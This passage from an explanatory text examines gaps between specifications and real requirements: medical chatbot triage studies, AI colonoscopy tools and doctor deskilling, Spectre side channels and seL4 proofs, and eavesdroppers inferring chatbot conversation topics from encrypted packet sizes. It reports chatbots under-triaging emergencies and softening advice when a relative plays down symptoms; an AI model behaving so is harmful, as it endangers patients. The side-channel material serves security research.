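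Participants still had to choose one of the five actions after reading the reply. Someone who followed the first reply would have chosen self-care, the least urgent of the five, for a condition that can kill. Someone who followed the second would still have had to choose between A&E and an ambulance. Bean and colleagues do not report what these two people chose, but their diagram of the study includes an invented participant with the same headache, who decides on urgent primary care after his chatbot suggests meningitis. He would have scored a point for the condition, because meningitis was on the list, but gone to the wrong place for care.

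### Examination questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical chatbots on questions from licensing examinations. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with how well people had done when using that model. Ten scenarios and three models gave 30 comparisons. The model's examination score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their score for choosing an action in 26. The two sets of scores were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while its users scored below 20 per cent on the scenario.

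An exam question sets out the relevant facts in medical language and offers a choice of answers. It tests whether a model can recognise gallstones from a good description, but not whether the model can get that description from someone with stomach pain, or whether that person will understand the reply.

Real people did much worse than simulated patients, although a simulation seems a better test because it at least involves a conversation. The team gave GPT-4o the scenarios and told it to play a patient without medical knowledge who describes the symptoms in everyday words. It then consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario, making 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right action 57.3 per cent. The models alone had named a condition in 95 per cent of cases, so the simulation reproduced part of the loss.

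The simulations were also poor predictors of which scenarios would cause trouble. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario for choosing an action, real people scored only two to three points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the scores. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real participants varied. A likely reason is that one model played all the patients. It was given the whole scenario each time and probably selected and described the symptoms in much the same way.

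### ChatGPT Health and the model's own errors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The researchers entered 60 written cases in 16 variants each and told the chatbot to pick one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. This isolates the model's own errors, because no members of the public took part who could forget a symptom or misread the advice.

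ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent option in 33 of 64 responses (52 per cent) when only the emergency department was correct. It also erred towards too much care, sending the patient to a doctor in 65 per cent of responses when staying at home was correct.

The 52 per cent figure comes from only two illnesses. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned a worsening asthma attack and 5 diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. After a reviewer noted that the test included few emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses to these new cases.

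The result also depends on how the model has to answer. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other recent models on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. Under the original instructions, which require a single-letter answer and forbid questions, the models underestimated the urgency in 17 per cent of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure was 50 per cent. It fell to 21 per cent when they kept the patient's words but asked for a single letter again.

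All the free answers that scored as too mild had told the patient to see a doctor that day. For ketoacidosis, they typically said to check blood sugar and ketones (the acids in question) at once, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. This advice was scored as less than an emergency. A doctor who reviewed two of the answers, one for each illness, considered them safe. The team did not test ChatGPT Health, so its results do not show that the product is safe, but they do show that 52 per cent is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies.

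Such conditional advice may be good medicine, but it requires a sick person to find a meter, take the reading and compare it with the right threshold. Someone else's opinion can also change the recommendation. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested borderline cases in which two neighbouring answers were both acceptable. Adding a remark, such as a relative playing down the symptoms, raised the share of changed recommendations from 3 to 13 per cent, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

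### Newer models and real symptoms

Bean and colleagues' participants were not ill. They earned £2.25 for reading about somebody else's symptoms, and they didn't feel the pain or fear that might make a patient more or less careful. They also couldn't answer a chatbot's question if the answer wasn't in the text. The models tested are also old now. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out its model in the study and that its current models were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

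Asking more questions doesn't help much if the chatbot has already given advice. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three newer models on four invented cases that begin with a vague message. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. One patient wrote of vomiting and possible food poisoning, and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping insulin. None of the three models began by asking about long-term illnesses or medicines. When the researchers added an instruction to ask first, the models held back advice in all 12 replies, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines. Each model was run only once per case, and the four cases were written to expose the problem.

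Better evidence that questions help comes from people with real symptoms. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, and their diagnoses were on average about 28 per cent more accurate. When the chatbot asked standard medical questions, its top five diagnoses included the correct one in 78 per cent of cases. The researchers could check the chatbot's diagnoses only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a professional.

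This suggests that a chatbot can recover much of what users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it or did next, and Bean and colleagues' participants lost more at that stage than at the first. Another Google study, Barr's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), also found benefits from a structured conversation, in a study of 802 American adults preparing for medical appointments. Participants' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings, so asking users whether a chatbot helped them is no substitute for checking what they understood.

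None of these newer studies compared the decisions of people using a current chatbot with those of similar people without one, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed. The models' own advice about what care to seek may not have improved much. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* (2025) describes a test of 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model chose the right level of care 78 per cent of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

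In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage at present. Bean and colleagues' results support this advice for diagnosis. For triage, their participants did about as badly with a search engine as with a chatbot, so someone who gives up the chatbot may not choose any better.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests in which the model can ask questions and receives answers written in advance. Such tests would show whether the model asks the right questions. To learn whether the student with the headache goes to hospital, researchers would still need a person to read the reply and decide.

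## Colonoscopy assistants and the skill of the doctors who use them

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera into the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining, mainly for growths called polyps. Some polyps are *adenomas*, benign tumours that can develop into cancer, and removing them early can prevent it. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to have fewer patients who later get bowel cancer.

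*Computer-aided detection* software (CADe) analyses the video during a colonoscopy and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a position statement from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE), cites a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with the software and 36.7 per cent without it.

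The specification, S, is roughly to mark likely polyps while the software is on. The requirement, R, is that fewer patients get bowel cancer, including those whose doctor has to work without the software. Getting from S to R assumes that doctors who use the software stay as good at finding adenomas on their own, and that the extra growths they find with it matter. Both assumptions are in doubt. Unlike the chatbot users, the people who rely on this software are specialists, and some of the possible harm occurs when it is off.

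### Nineteen doctors in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced a CADe tool in late 2021. The clinics were taking part in a trial that switched the tool on or off automatically by date, so the researchers could examine how doctors who used the tool on some days performed without it on other days.

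They examined records of colonoscopies done without the tool in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Before the clinics introduced the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, on days when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they actually found. The rate fell at all four clinics.

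On days when the tool was on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. A clinic that looked only at the months after the tool was introduced would see a higher rate with it than without it and might credit it with an improvement, although both rates were below the original 28.4 per cent.

The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, and the doctors found six cancers before the assistants were introduced and eight after. But these growths are rare, and the confidence interval for advanced adenomas includes a fall of nearly half.

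### Fewer adenomas found, or fewer to find

The detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

detection rate = (share of patients with an adenoma) × (share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one)

Suppose 40 per cent of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds an adenoma in 71 per cent of those patients. The detection rate across all patients is then 28.4 per cent. It falls to 22.4 per cent if the doctor gets worse and finds an adenoma in only 56 per cent of the patients who have one, or if the doctor is as good as before but only 31.5 per cent of patients have an adenoma.

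Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors changed. They think people who get used to such support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it, but they don't know what the doctors did differently. Romańczyk said in Science in Poland's *Polish study finds AI may affect doctors' diagnostic accuracy* that doctors might see less without the tool or do the examination differently.

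The patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the tool arrived. This freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the tool. If these patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

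The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were 60 or older, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the assistants were introduced. But the median age had fallen from 62 to 59, and a split at 60 can miss age differences within each group. The reason for the examination was also unknown for 37 per cent of patients.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, proposed workload as another explanation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. Doctors with twice as many patients may be tired or hurried. But the extra colonoscopies partly replaced screening ones that the study did not count, so the doctors' total workload may have risen by less than that. Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the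 doctors may have changed their habits instead.

The detection rate on days with the tool also suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms. If it had worked as well here and the patients had stayed the same, doctors using it should have found adenomas in about 34 per cent of patients. They found them in 25.3 per cent.

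Budzyń and colleagues argue instead that in many trials, the doctors who worked without the tool on some days had used it on others, and may have become worse at working alone. The trials would then exaggerate the tool's benefit by comparing it with weakened unaided performance. This is possible, but the Polish data can't settle it. A comparison with similar clinics without the tool would have shown whether detection fell there in the same months.

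The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". But in their December 2025 reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for better studies to find out whether the effect is real. The more cautious description fits the evidence better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also treats the finding as an early signal.

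### Detection after the tool is removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had a CADe tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Before the study, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The study counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

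| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | Without it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the tool. When they later worked without it, neither group did detectably worse than before they had used it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted for differences between patients. The comparable Polish figure was 0.70, so a lasting fall of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

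In the Polish study, doctors kept switching between days with and without the tool, while the doctors in the Norwegian study had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool. Romańczyk's team could not check this because the mix of patients kept changing.

There are other ways to reconcile the results. The Norwegian count left out the smallest polyps, so it could have missed a decline in finding them. The tool did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after they began, and ordinary practice in that time could have made up for any skill they lost. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

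Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which is closer to the Polish one because it tracked colonoscopies done without the tool after doctors had started using it. Detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But over three years, doctors could again have improved for other reasons.

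Learning with the tool may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors in Poland and reported better quality measures in later colonoscopies by those who had trained with it. Six doctors are too few to be conclusive, but a beginner who sees the tool mark polyps may learn what to look for, whereas an expert already knows this and has more skill to lose by looking less carefully.

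### Whether the lost skill matters

If the tool were always available, doctors might not need to be as good without it. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, makes this point in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, an article about the Polish study. He notes that new technology has often made old skills obsolete without harming anyone. Many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, which eighteenth-century doctors had to do.

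Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, replies in the same article that AI needs long-term human supervision. A model's performance can change after training as the world around it changes. A doctor who can no longer find polyps alone will find it harder to notice when the tool starts missing them. The tool can also become unavailable. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, gave cyberattacks and compromised IT systems as possible causes in comments on the study to the Science Media Centre.

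van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to speak of "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to something else. In a colonoscopy, they might spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the parts of the bowel that are hard to see. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. It recommends measuring performance with and without the tool separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the tool off.

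This is a reasonable plan, but it depends on the tool leaving doctors time for something more useful. In the pooled trials, doctors took slightly longer to withdraw the camera with the tool (10.3 minutes) than without it (9.7 minutes). The Polish study did not record withdrawal time, so it can't show whether the doctors used any spare attention well.

### Automation bias

A tool can also make a doctor perform worse while using it, through *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A doctor may mistake healthy tissue for a polyp because the tool drew a box around it, or miss an adenoma because the tool didn't mark it.

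Suppose a tool marks 90 of every 100 adenomas, as its maker claims, and a careful doctor finds 80% of adenomas, both among those the tool marks and among those it misses. If the doctor also accepts every correct mark, the two together find 98, because the doctor catches 8 of the 10 that the tool misses. A doctor who relies only on the marks finds 90. The tool misses the same 10 in both cases, which is within its stated accuracy, but the second doctor finds none of them.

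A doctor can lose skill even if the tool makes no mistakes. If months of relying on the tool reduce the number of adenomas the doctor finds alone from 80 to 65, patients are worse off on days without it, even if every box it drew was correct. A perfect tool might make this worse, because the doctor would never have a reason to look outside the boxes.

Doctors may feel safer agreeing with an AI tool than overruling it. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, told the Science Media Centre that a doctor who overrules the tool and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision.

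Experiments support parts of this account. A study by Troya and colleagues, described in a letter by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, tracked doctors' eyes. With AI assistance, the doctors moved their eyes less across the bowel lining and mistook normal lining for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that the doctors were looking for the AI's marks rather than for polyps. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected help from a computer. They caution that such early experiments need to be confirmed in real clinics, using outcomes that matter to patients.

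The risk is greatest for growths that the tool is bad at finding. Sessile serrated lesions are polyps that can also lead to cancer but look different from ordinary adenomas. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 28 trials in which AI greatly reduced the share of adenomas that doctors missed but made no significant difference for these lesions. The adenoma detection rate in the Polish study did not include them, so it would not have shown a decline in finding them. Better interfaces may reduce over-reliance, but a hospital would also have to measure what doctors find outside the boxes the tool draws on the screen.

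### More polyps and perhaps fewer cancers

Even a doctor who loses no skill and never defers to a wrong box may prevent few cancers by using the tool. The adenoma detection rate counts a patient with one 3-millimetre adenoma the same as a patient with a large one, though the large one is much more likely to become cancer. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 colonoscopies and reports that doctors found adenomas in 29.5 per cent of patients when they used AI and 27.3 per cent when they didn't. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny. The rate for advanced adenomas was 5.6 per cent with AI and 5.7 per cent without.

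The pooled trials are somewhat more favourable. With the tool, doctors found advanced growths in 12.7 per cent of patients, compared with 11.5 per cent without it. They also found polyps that were not going to turn into cancer in more patients, 34.0 per cent compared with 28.8 per cent. However, in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial published in 2026, highly experienced doctors found about as many adenomas without the tool as with it.

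A doctor who finds a harmless polyp usually removes it, a laboratory may have to examine it, and the patient may have to come back for more colonoscopies. Doctors call it *overdiagnosis* when they find something that would never have caused trouble in the patient's lifetime. At the time of the examination, nobody can tell which small adenomas will never cause trouble.

According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, no randomised trial has shown that the tools reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it. The experts who write guidelines therefore rely on a computer model, which simulated 100,000 people aged 60 to 69 for ten years. Its results per 10,000 people were:

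| Over ten years | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | – | – | 635 more |

For each cancer prevented, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies. The model did not predict more bleeding or perforations of the bowel.

The estimate of 11 fewer cancers may be too high. The model took the relationship between doctors' detection rates and their patients' later cancers from an observational study and applied it to the rise in detection that the tool produces. But a doctor with a high detection rate is probably careful in general and finds dangerous growths as well as tiny ones. A tool that mainly helps find more tiny adenomas could raise a doctor's rate just as much but prevent fewer cancers. Like cost in the care-management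 software, the detection rate would then be a measure that usually goes along with what matters but can improve without it.

Three guideline panels reviewed largely the same evidence and reached different conclusions. ESGE recommends the tools for screening and for follow-up of earlier polyps, but only weakly, after a vote of 13 to 6. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against them. A panel convened by the medical journal *The BMJ* recommended against them, as The Hospitalist (2025) reported.

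The panels disagreed mainly about how to weigh a small, uncertain benefit against a more certain burden. Benjamin Lebwohl, who helped write the American guideline, said in *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* (Becker's ASC) that he was confident AI would lead to more polyps removed and more colonoscopies, but less sure how much it would reduce cancer. Most of the ESGE panel thought that well-informed patients who had already decided to have a colonoscopy would accept more follow-up for a chance of avoiding cancer. The minority thought the benefit was too small to justify the extra examinations and overdiagnosis.

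The ESGE panel voted in December 2024, eight months before the Polish study appeared. The panel's list of outcomes included cancers, deaths, missed adenomas and complications, but not how well doctors perform when the tool is off.

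## Processors that compute correctly and leak secrets

The harm in the cases so far was unintended, but an adversary can also cause harm deliberately just by observing a system, without sending it false commands or readings. A machine may take slightly longer, or draw slightly more power, to handle one secret than another. Engineers call such a source of information a *side channel*. Researchers have recovered secret keys from devices' power consumption, electromagnetic radiation and sounds.

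In January 2018, *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) described how one program could read another's secrets through a side channel inside the processor, even though the processor gave both programs correct results. The affected processors came from Intel, AMD and ARM, whose designs run in billions of devices.

### Working ahead on a guess

Fetching a value from main memory can take several hundred clock cycles, and a processor could do a lot of other work in that time. Programs often reach a point where the next step depends on a value that hasn't arrived yet. For example, a program may have to check that a request is within the permitted limits before it looks anything up. Instead of waiting, the processor guesses how the check will turn out, based on how earlier ones did. It saves a copy of its current state and works ahead. If the guess was right, it keeps the results.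 Otherwise, it discards them, returns to the saved state and takes the other path. This technique, called *speculative execution*, gives programs the same results as waiting would.

But the discarded work leaves a trace in the cache, a small, fast memory where processors keep recently used data. Data fetched on a wrong guess stay there after the processor has thrown the results away, so the next read of those data is quicker. Anyone who can time such reads can work out which data the processor fetched. If the choice of data depended on a secret, the timing reveals something about the secret.

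Something similar could happen in a pharmacy. A man asks to collect his neighbour's prescription. While the pharmacist checks whether he is allowed to, her assistant fetches the medicine from the storeroom and puts it under the counter. The man doesn't have permission, so the pharmacist refuses and tells him nothing. He then asks to see a packet of each of four common medicines. Three take a minute to arrive and the fourth appears at once, so he learns which one his neighbour takes even though the pharmacist applied the rule correctly.

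In a Spectre attack, the adversary also influences the guess by first giving the processor a history that makes the wrong guess likely. Kocher and colleagues used this method to read the whole memory of a test program, including the secrets they had put in it. They also wrote a script, of the kind web pages run in a visitor's browser, that read data from the browser's memory. The attacks worked on several Intel processors and on phone processors from Samsung and Qualcomm, and the team confirmed that AMD's Ryzen processors were also vulnerable.

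The attacks could reveal data but not change it. They mainly endangered computers where an adversary could run code on the same processor as the victim. This is common, since most people's browsers run scripts from sites they know nothing about.

### A flaw or a design decision

A processor's specification is its *instruction set architecture*, which defines what each instruction does to the data that programs can see. It does not specify how long the instruction takes or what happens in the cache. The vulnerable processors met this specification, S, because every program got the results that its instructions define. The requirement, R, was that no program can learn another's secrets. The domain assumption, D, was that discarded work leaves nothing an outsider can observe. Kocher and colleagues explain that processors undo wrong guesses to keep the results correct, and that people had therefore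 assumed the guesses did not matter for security.

Manufacturers had treated the guessing as a feature. AMD advertised that its Ryzen processors contained a neural network that "learns to predict what future pathway an application will take". Intel's manual described certain instructions as constraining speculative execution because the processor discards the results, but it did not promise that the discarded work would leave no traces. After reading a draft of the paper, Intel's engineers told the researchers that they would redefine one instruction as blocking speculative execution. Intel had not previously defined how that instruction affected speculation.

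Spectre could still be called a flaw. Kocher and colleagues point out that nearly all software security relies on the processor to carry out programs faithfully, including their safety checks, and a speculating processor does run past a check that is about to fail. This breaks the specification only if the specification covers work that the processor later discards. A related attack called Meltdown looks more like a malfunction, because it used a weakness specific to Intel processors that let speculative instructions get around memory protection. Spectre doesn't need that weakness, because its speculative instructions read only memory that the victim program is allowed to read.

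A compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions, could stop speculation by inserting a barrier after every point where the processor might guess, but Kocher and colleagues expected this to slow programs severely. Protecting only the sensitive parts of a program would not be enough, because an adversary can exploit its other code. Companies would also have to recompile their old software. An update that disabled speculation in existing processors would slow them significantly, if it was possible at all. Keeping speculative data out of the cache would still leave other traces, such as delays when two programs need the same arithmetic unit.

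The researchers did not measure these drawbacks, and they regarded all such fixes as stopgaps. For the long term, they wanted instruction set architectures to specify what a processor may and may not leak.

### Two runs instead of one

Testing a processor's results more thoroughly would not have exposed Spectre. A system is functionally correct if the specification allows each of its runs, taken alone, but whether it keeps data confidential depends on how its runs compare with one another.

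Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give a small example in *Hyperproperties*, simplified slightly here. A clinic's computer holds one secret bit, h, which is 1 if a certain patient has HIV and 0 if not. The specification requires a program to print either 0 or 1 and leaves the choice to the programmer.

| | Output if h = 0 | Output if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Program A, which always prints 0 | 0 | 0 |
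| Program B, which prints h | 0 | 1 |

Both programs are correct. Program B outputs 0 for a patient without HIV and 1 for a patient with it, and the specification allows either output. A tester who checks each run separately will find no error, but anyone who knows how program B works can read the patient's diagnosis off the screen. The tester can detect the leak only by comparing the two runs and seeing that changing the secret changed the output.

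A stricter specification would not help if it still judged runs one at a time, because no such rule can accept every program that keeps the secret and reject every program that prints it. If we write each run as a pair (secret, output), program A has the runs (0,0) and (1,0), and an equally harmless program that always prints 1 has the runs (0,1) and (1,1). A rule that accepts both programs must allow all four runs, as the existing specification does. It must then also accept program B, which prints the secret and has the runs (0,0) and (1,1).

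In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a property that does make the comparison, called *noninterference*. As Clarkson and Schneider describe it, some users have high clearance and others low, and removing every command of the high users must not change anything the low users observe. In a hospital, the high user might be a psychiatrist and the low user a receptionist. If the psychiatrist had made no entries, the receptionist's screen should look exactly the same.

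Clarkson and Schneider gave the general class of such properties a name. They treat a system as the set T of all its possible runs, which they call traces. An ordinary property P is a set of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if every one of its runs is acceptable:

T ⊆ P

A *hyperproperty* H is a set of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it if the whole set of runs is one of them:

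T ∈ H

The first formula explains why program B passes. Engineers usually develop software by *refinement*, starting with a loose specification and removing options until only one behaviour is left. If every run in a set is acceptable, every run in a subset is too, so refinement can never break an ordinary property, but it can break a hyperproperty. The loose specification in the example keeps h secret because both outputs are possible whatever h is. Program B removes half of the options, which reveals h.

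Some security rules, such as access control, are ordinary properties. Access control requires each operation to be within the requester's rights, so an auditor can check it one request at a time. A hospital's records system could pass such an audit by refusing every unauthorised request, yet still let a receptionist learn about diagnoses from how long the refusals take. All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined were hyperproperties, but they did not claim that all such policies are, because information flow has no universally accepted definition.

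Noninterference also depends on what the outsider can observe. Program A satisfies it if the receptionist sees only the printed bit. If program A took a second longer whenever h was 1, it would still print 0 every time, but the receptionist could learn the diagnosis by timing it. Probabilities matter too. A program that prints h 99 times out of 100, and the opposite bit otherwise, can print either bit whatever h is, so a check that compares only which outputs are possible would miss the leak.

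### What the seL4 proofs cover

Researchers can still prove some security properties. They have proved a form of noninterference for seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory access and keeps programs apart).

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) first proved the functional correctness of the seL4 kernel, meaning that its code always follows its specification. A computer checked the proof, which took about 25 person-years. In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added a separate proof about information flow, which covers 8,830 lines of code. This proof treats the computer's programs and memory as divided into partitions, with a policy that states which partitions may send information to which others.

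The theorem compares two runs whose starting states agree on the scheduler's data and on everything a given partition is permitted to learn about, but differ elsewhere. Whenever both runs have taken the same number of steps, that partition must look the same in each.

Murray and colleagues ran into the problem of program B in practice. Their specification left some choices open, and the real kernel sometimes made these choices based on internal data that was not in the specification. Programs could see the result, so each case was a potential leak even though the kernel was behaving correctly. The team had to rewrite the specification so that it left no choice open that a program could observe, and then prove functional correctness again. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

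The proof also revealed a leak in how seL4 deletes shared objects. The kernel deletes such an object once the last program sharing it gives up its access, so one program could find out whether another still had access. This surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. The researchers left the code unchanged and required whoever sets up the system to keep a copy of the access right to each shared object somewhere no program can reach, so that no program ever holds the last one.

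Each proof has its own assumptions. The list below combines those that Murray and colleagues state with those in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, a page by the project:

| Assumption | Functional correctness | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Needed | Needed |
| The kernel's start-up code and its few hundred lines of assembly code are correct | Needed | Needed |
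| Devices that access memory directly are absent or do not misbehave | Needed | Needed |
| Someone has set up the partitions correctly and disabled all interrupts except the timer's | Not needed | Needed |
| The model of the hardware includes every channel through which information could leak | Not needed | Needed |

The project states that the last assumption is false. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in its model, which include memory and the processor's registers but not timing. For instance, a program can delay the next program's start by making a request to the kernel just before its own turn ends. Programs can also affect each other's speed through a shared cache. The seL4 white paper acknowledges that the confidentiality proof does not rule out the timing channels that Spectre uses.

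Preventing timing leaks requires help from the hardware. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that every part of the processor that keeps traces of past work must be either divided between programs or cleared before the next program runs, and that switching programs must always take the same time. The Intel-type and Arm processors that an earlier study evaluated had no instructions for clearing many of these parts. A prototype built with ETH Zürich on RISC-V, an open processor design, has them. The proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on such hardware is still under way.

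The fault can be traced to vague specifications. If a specification fixed everything that an outsider can observe, including the timing, and none of it depended on a secret, every correct system would keep the secret. The seL4 team took this approach to the choices that programs could see, but it is much harder to apply to timing. Because instruction sets do not define speed, manufacturers can make a new processor faster without breaking old programs, and a specification that fixed the timing of every instruction would take that freedom away. It would also protect only against the observations that its writers thought to include.

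A proof about a specification may also not cover everything users expect. According to Sison, nobody has yet proved that seL4 does everything its reference manual would lead a programmer to expect.

### Encrypted traffic from health websites

Medical information can leak in the same way on its way across the internet. Websites protect it with encryption, which makes the content unreadable to anyone without the key. It does not hide how much data is passing or when. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express this as a formula, in which C is a small constant:

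size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

Suppose a health website offers a menu of three conditions and sends back a page about the one the user picks. The page on asthma is 14,200 bytes, the page on depression 15,900 and the page on HIV 17,300. Someone on the user's wireless network cannot read the page the user receives. But they can visit the website themselves, note the three lengths and compare them with the amount of data sent to the user.

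These figures are invented, but such leaks do occur. *Side-Channel Leaks in Web Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2010) reported that prominent web applications were leaking detailed sensitive information despite encryption. It traced the leaks to the fact that a web application runs partly in the browser and partly on a distant server, so some of its internal steps have to cross the network, whereas a desktop program's steps stay on the computer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2010), several of whom had worked on the first study, wrote that the leaked information included users' health profiles and family incomes.

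The website could hide the choice by padding every page to 17,300 bytes. An asthma patient would then download 3,100 bytes of padding. The site would also have to make all three pages take equally long to arrive.

### Guessing the topic of a chatbot conversation

Chatbots leak more because they send their answers in pieces. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token to the user as soon as it is ready. An eavesdropper then sees a long series of encrypted packets whose sizes depend on the lengths of the tokens.

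McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether this is enough to reveal what a conversation is about. They imagined an adversary who can watch the traffic, such as an internet provider, a government or somebody in the same café. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, their chosen sensitive topic, and put each to 28 commercial models up to 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. Then they trained software to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the packets alone, and tested it on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

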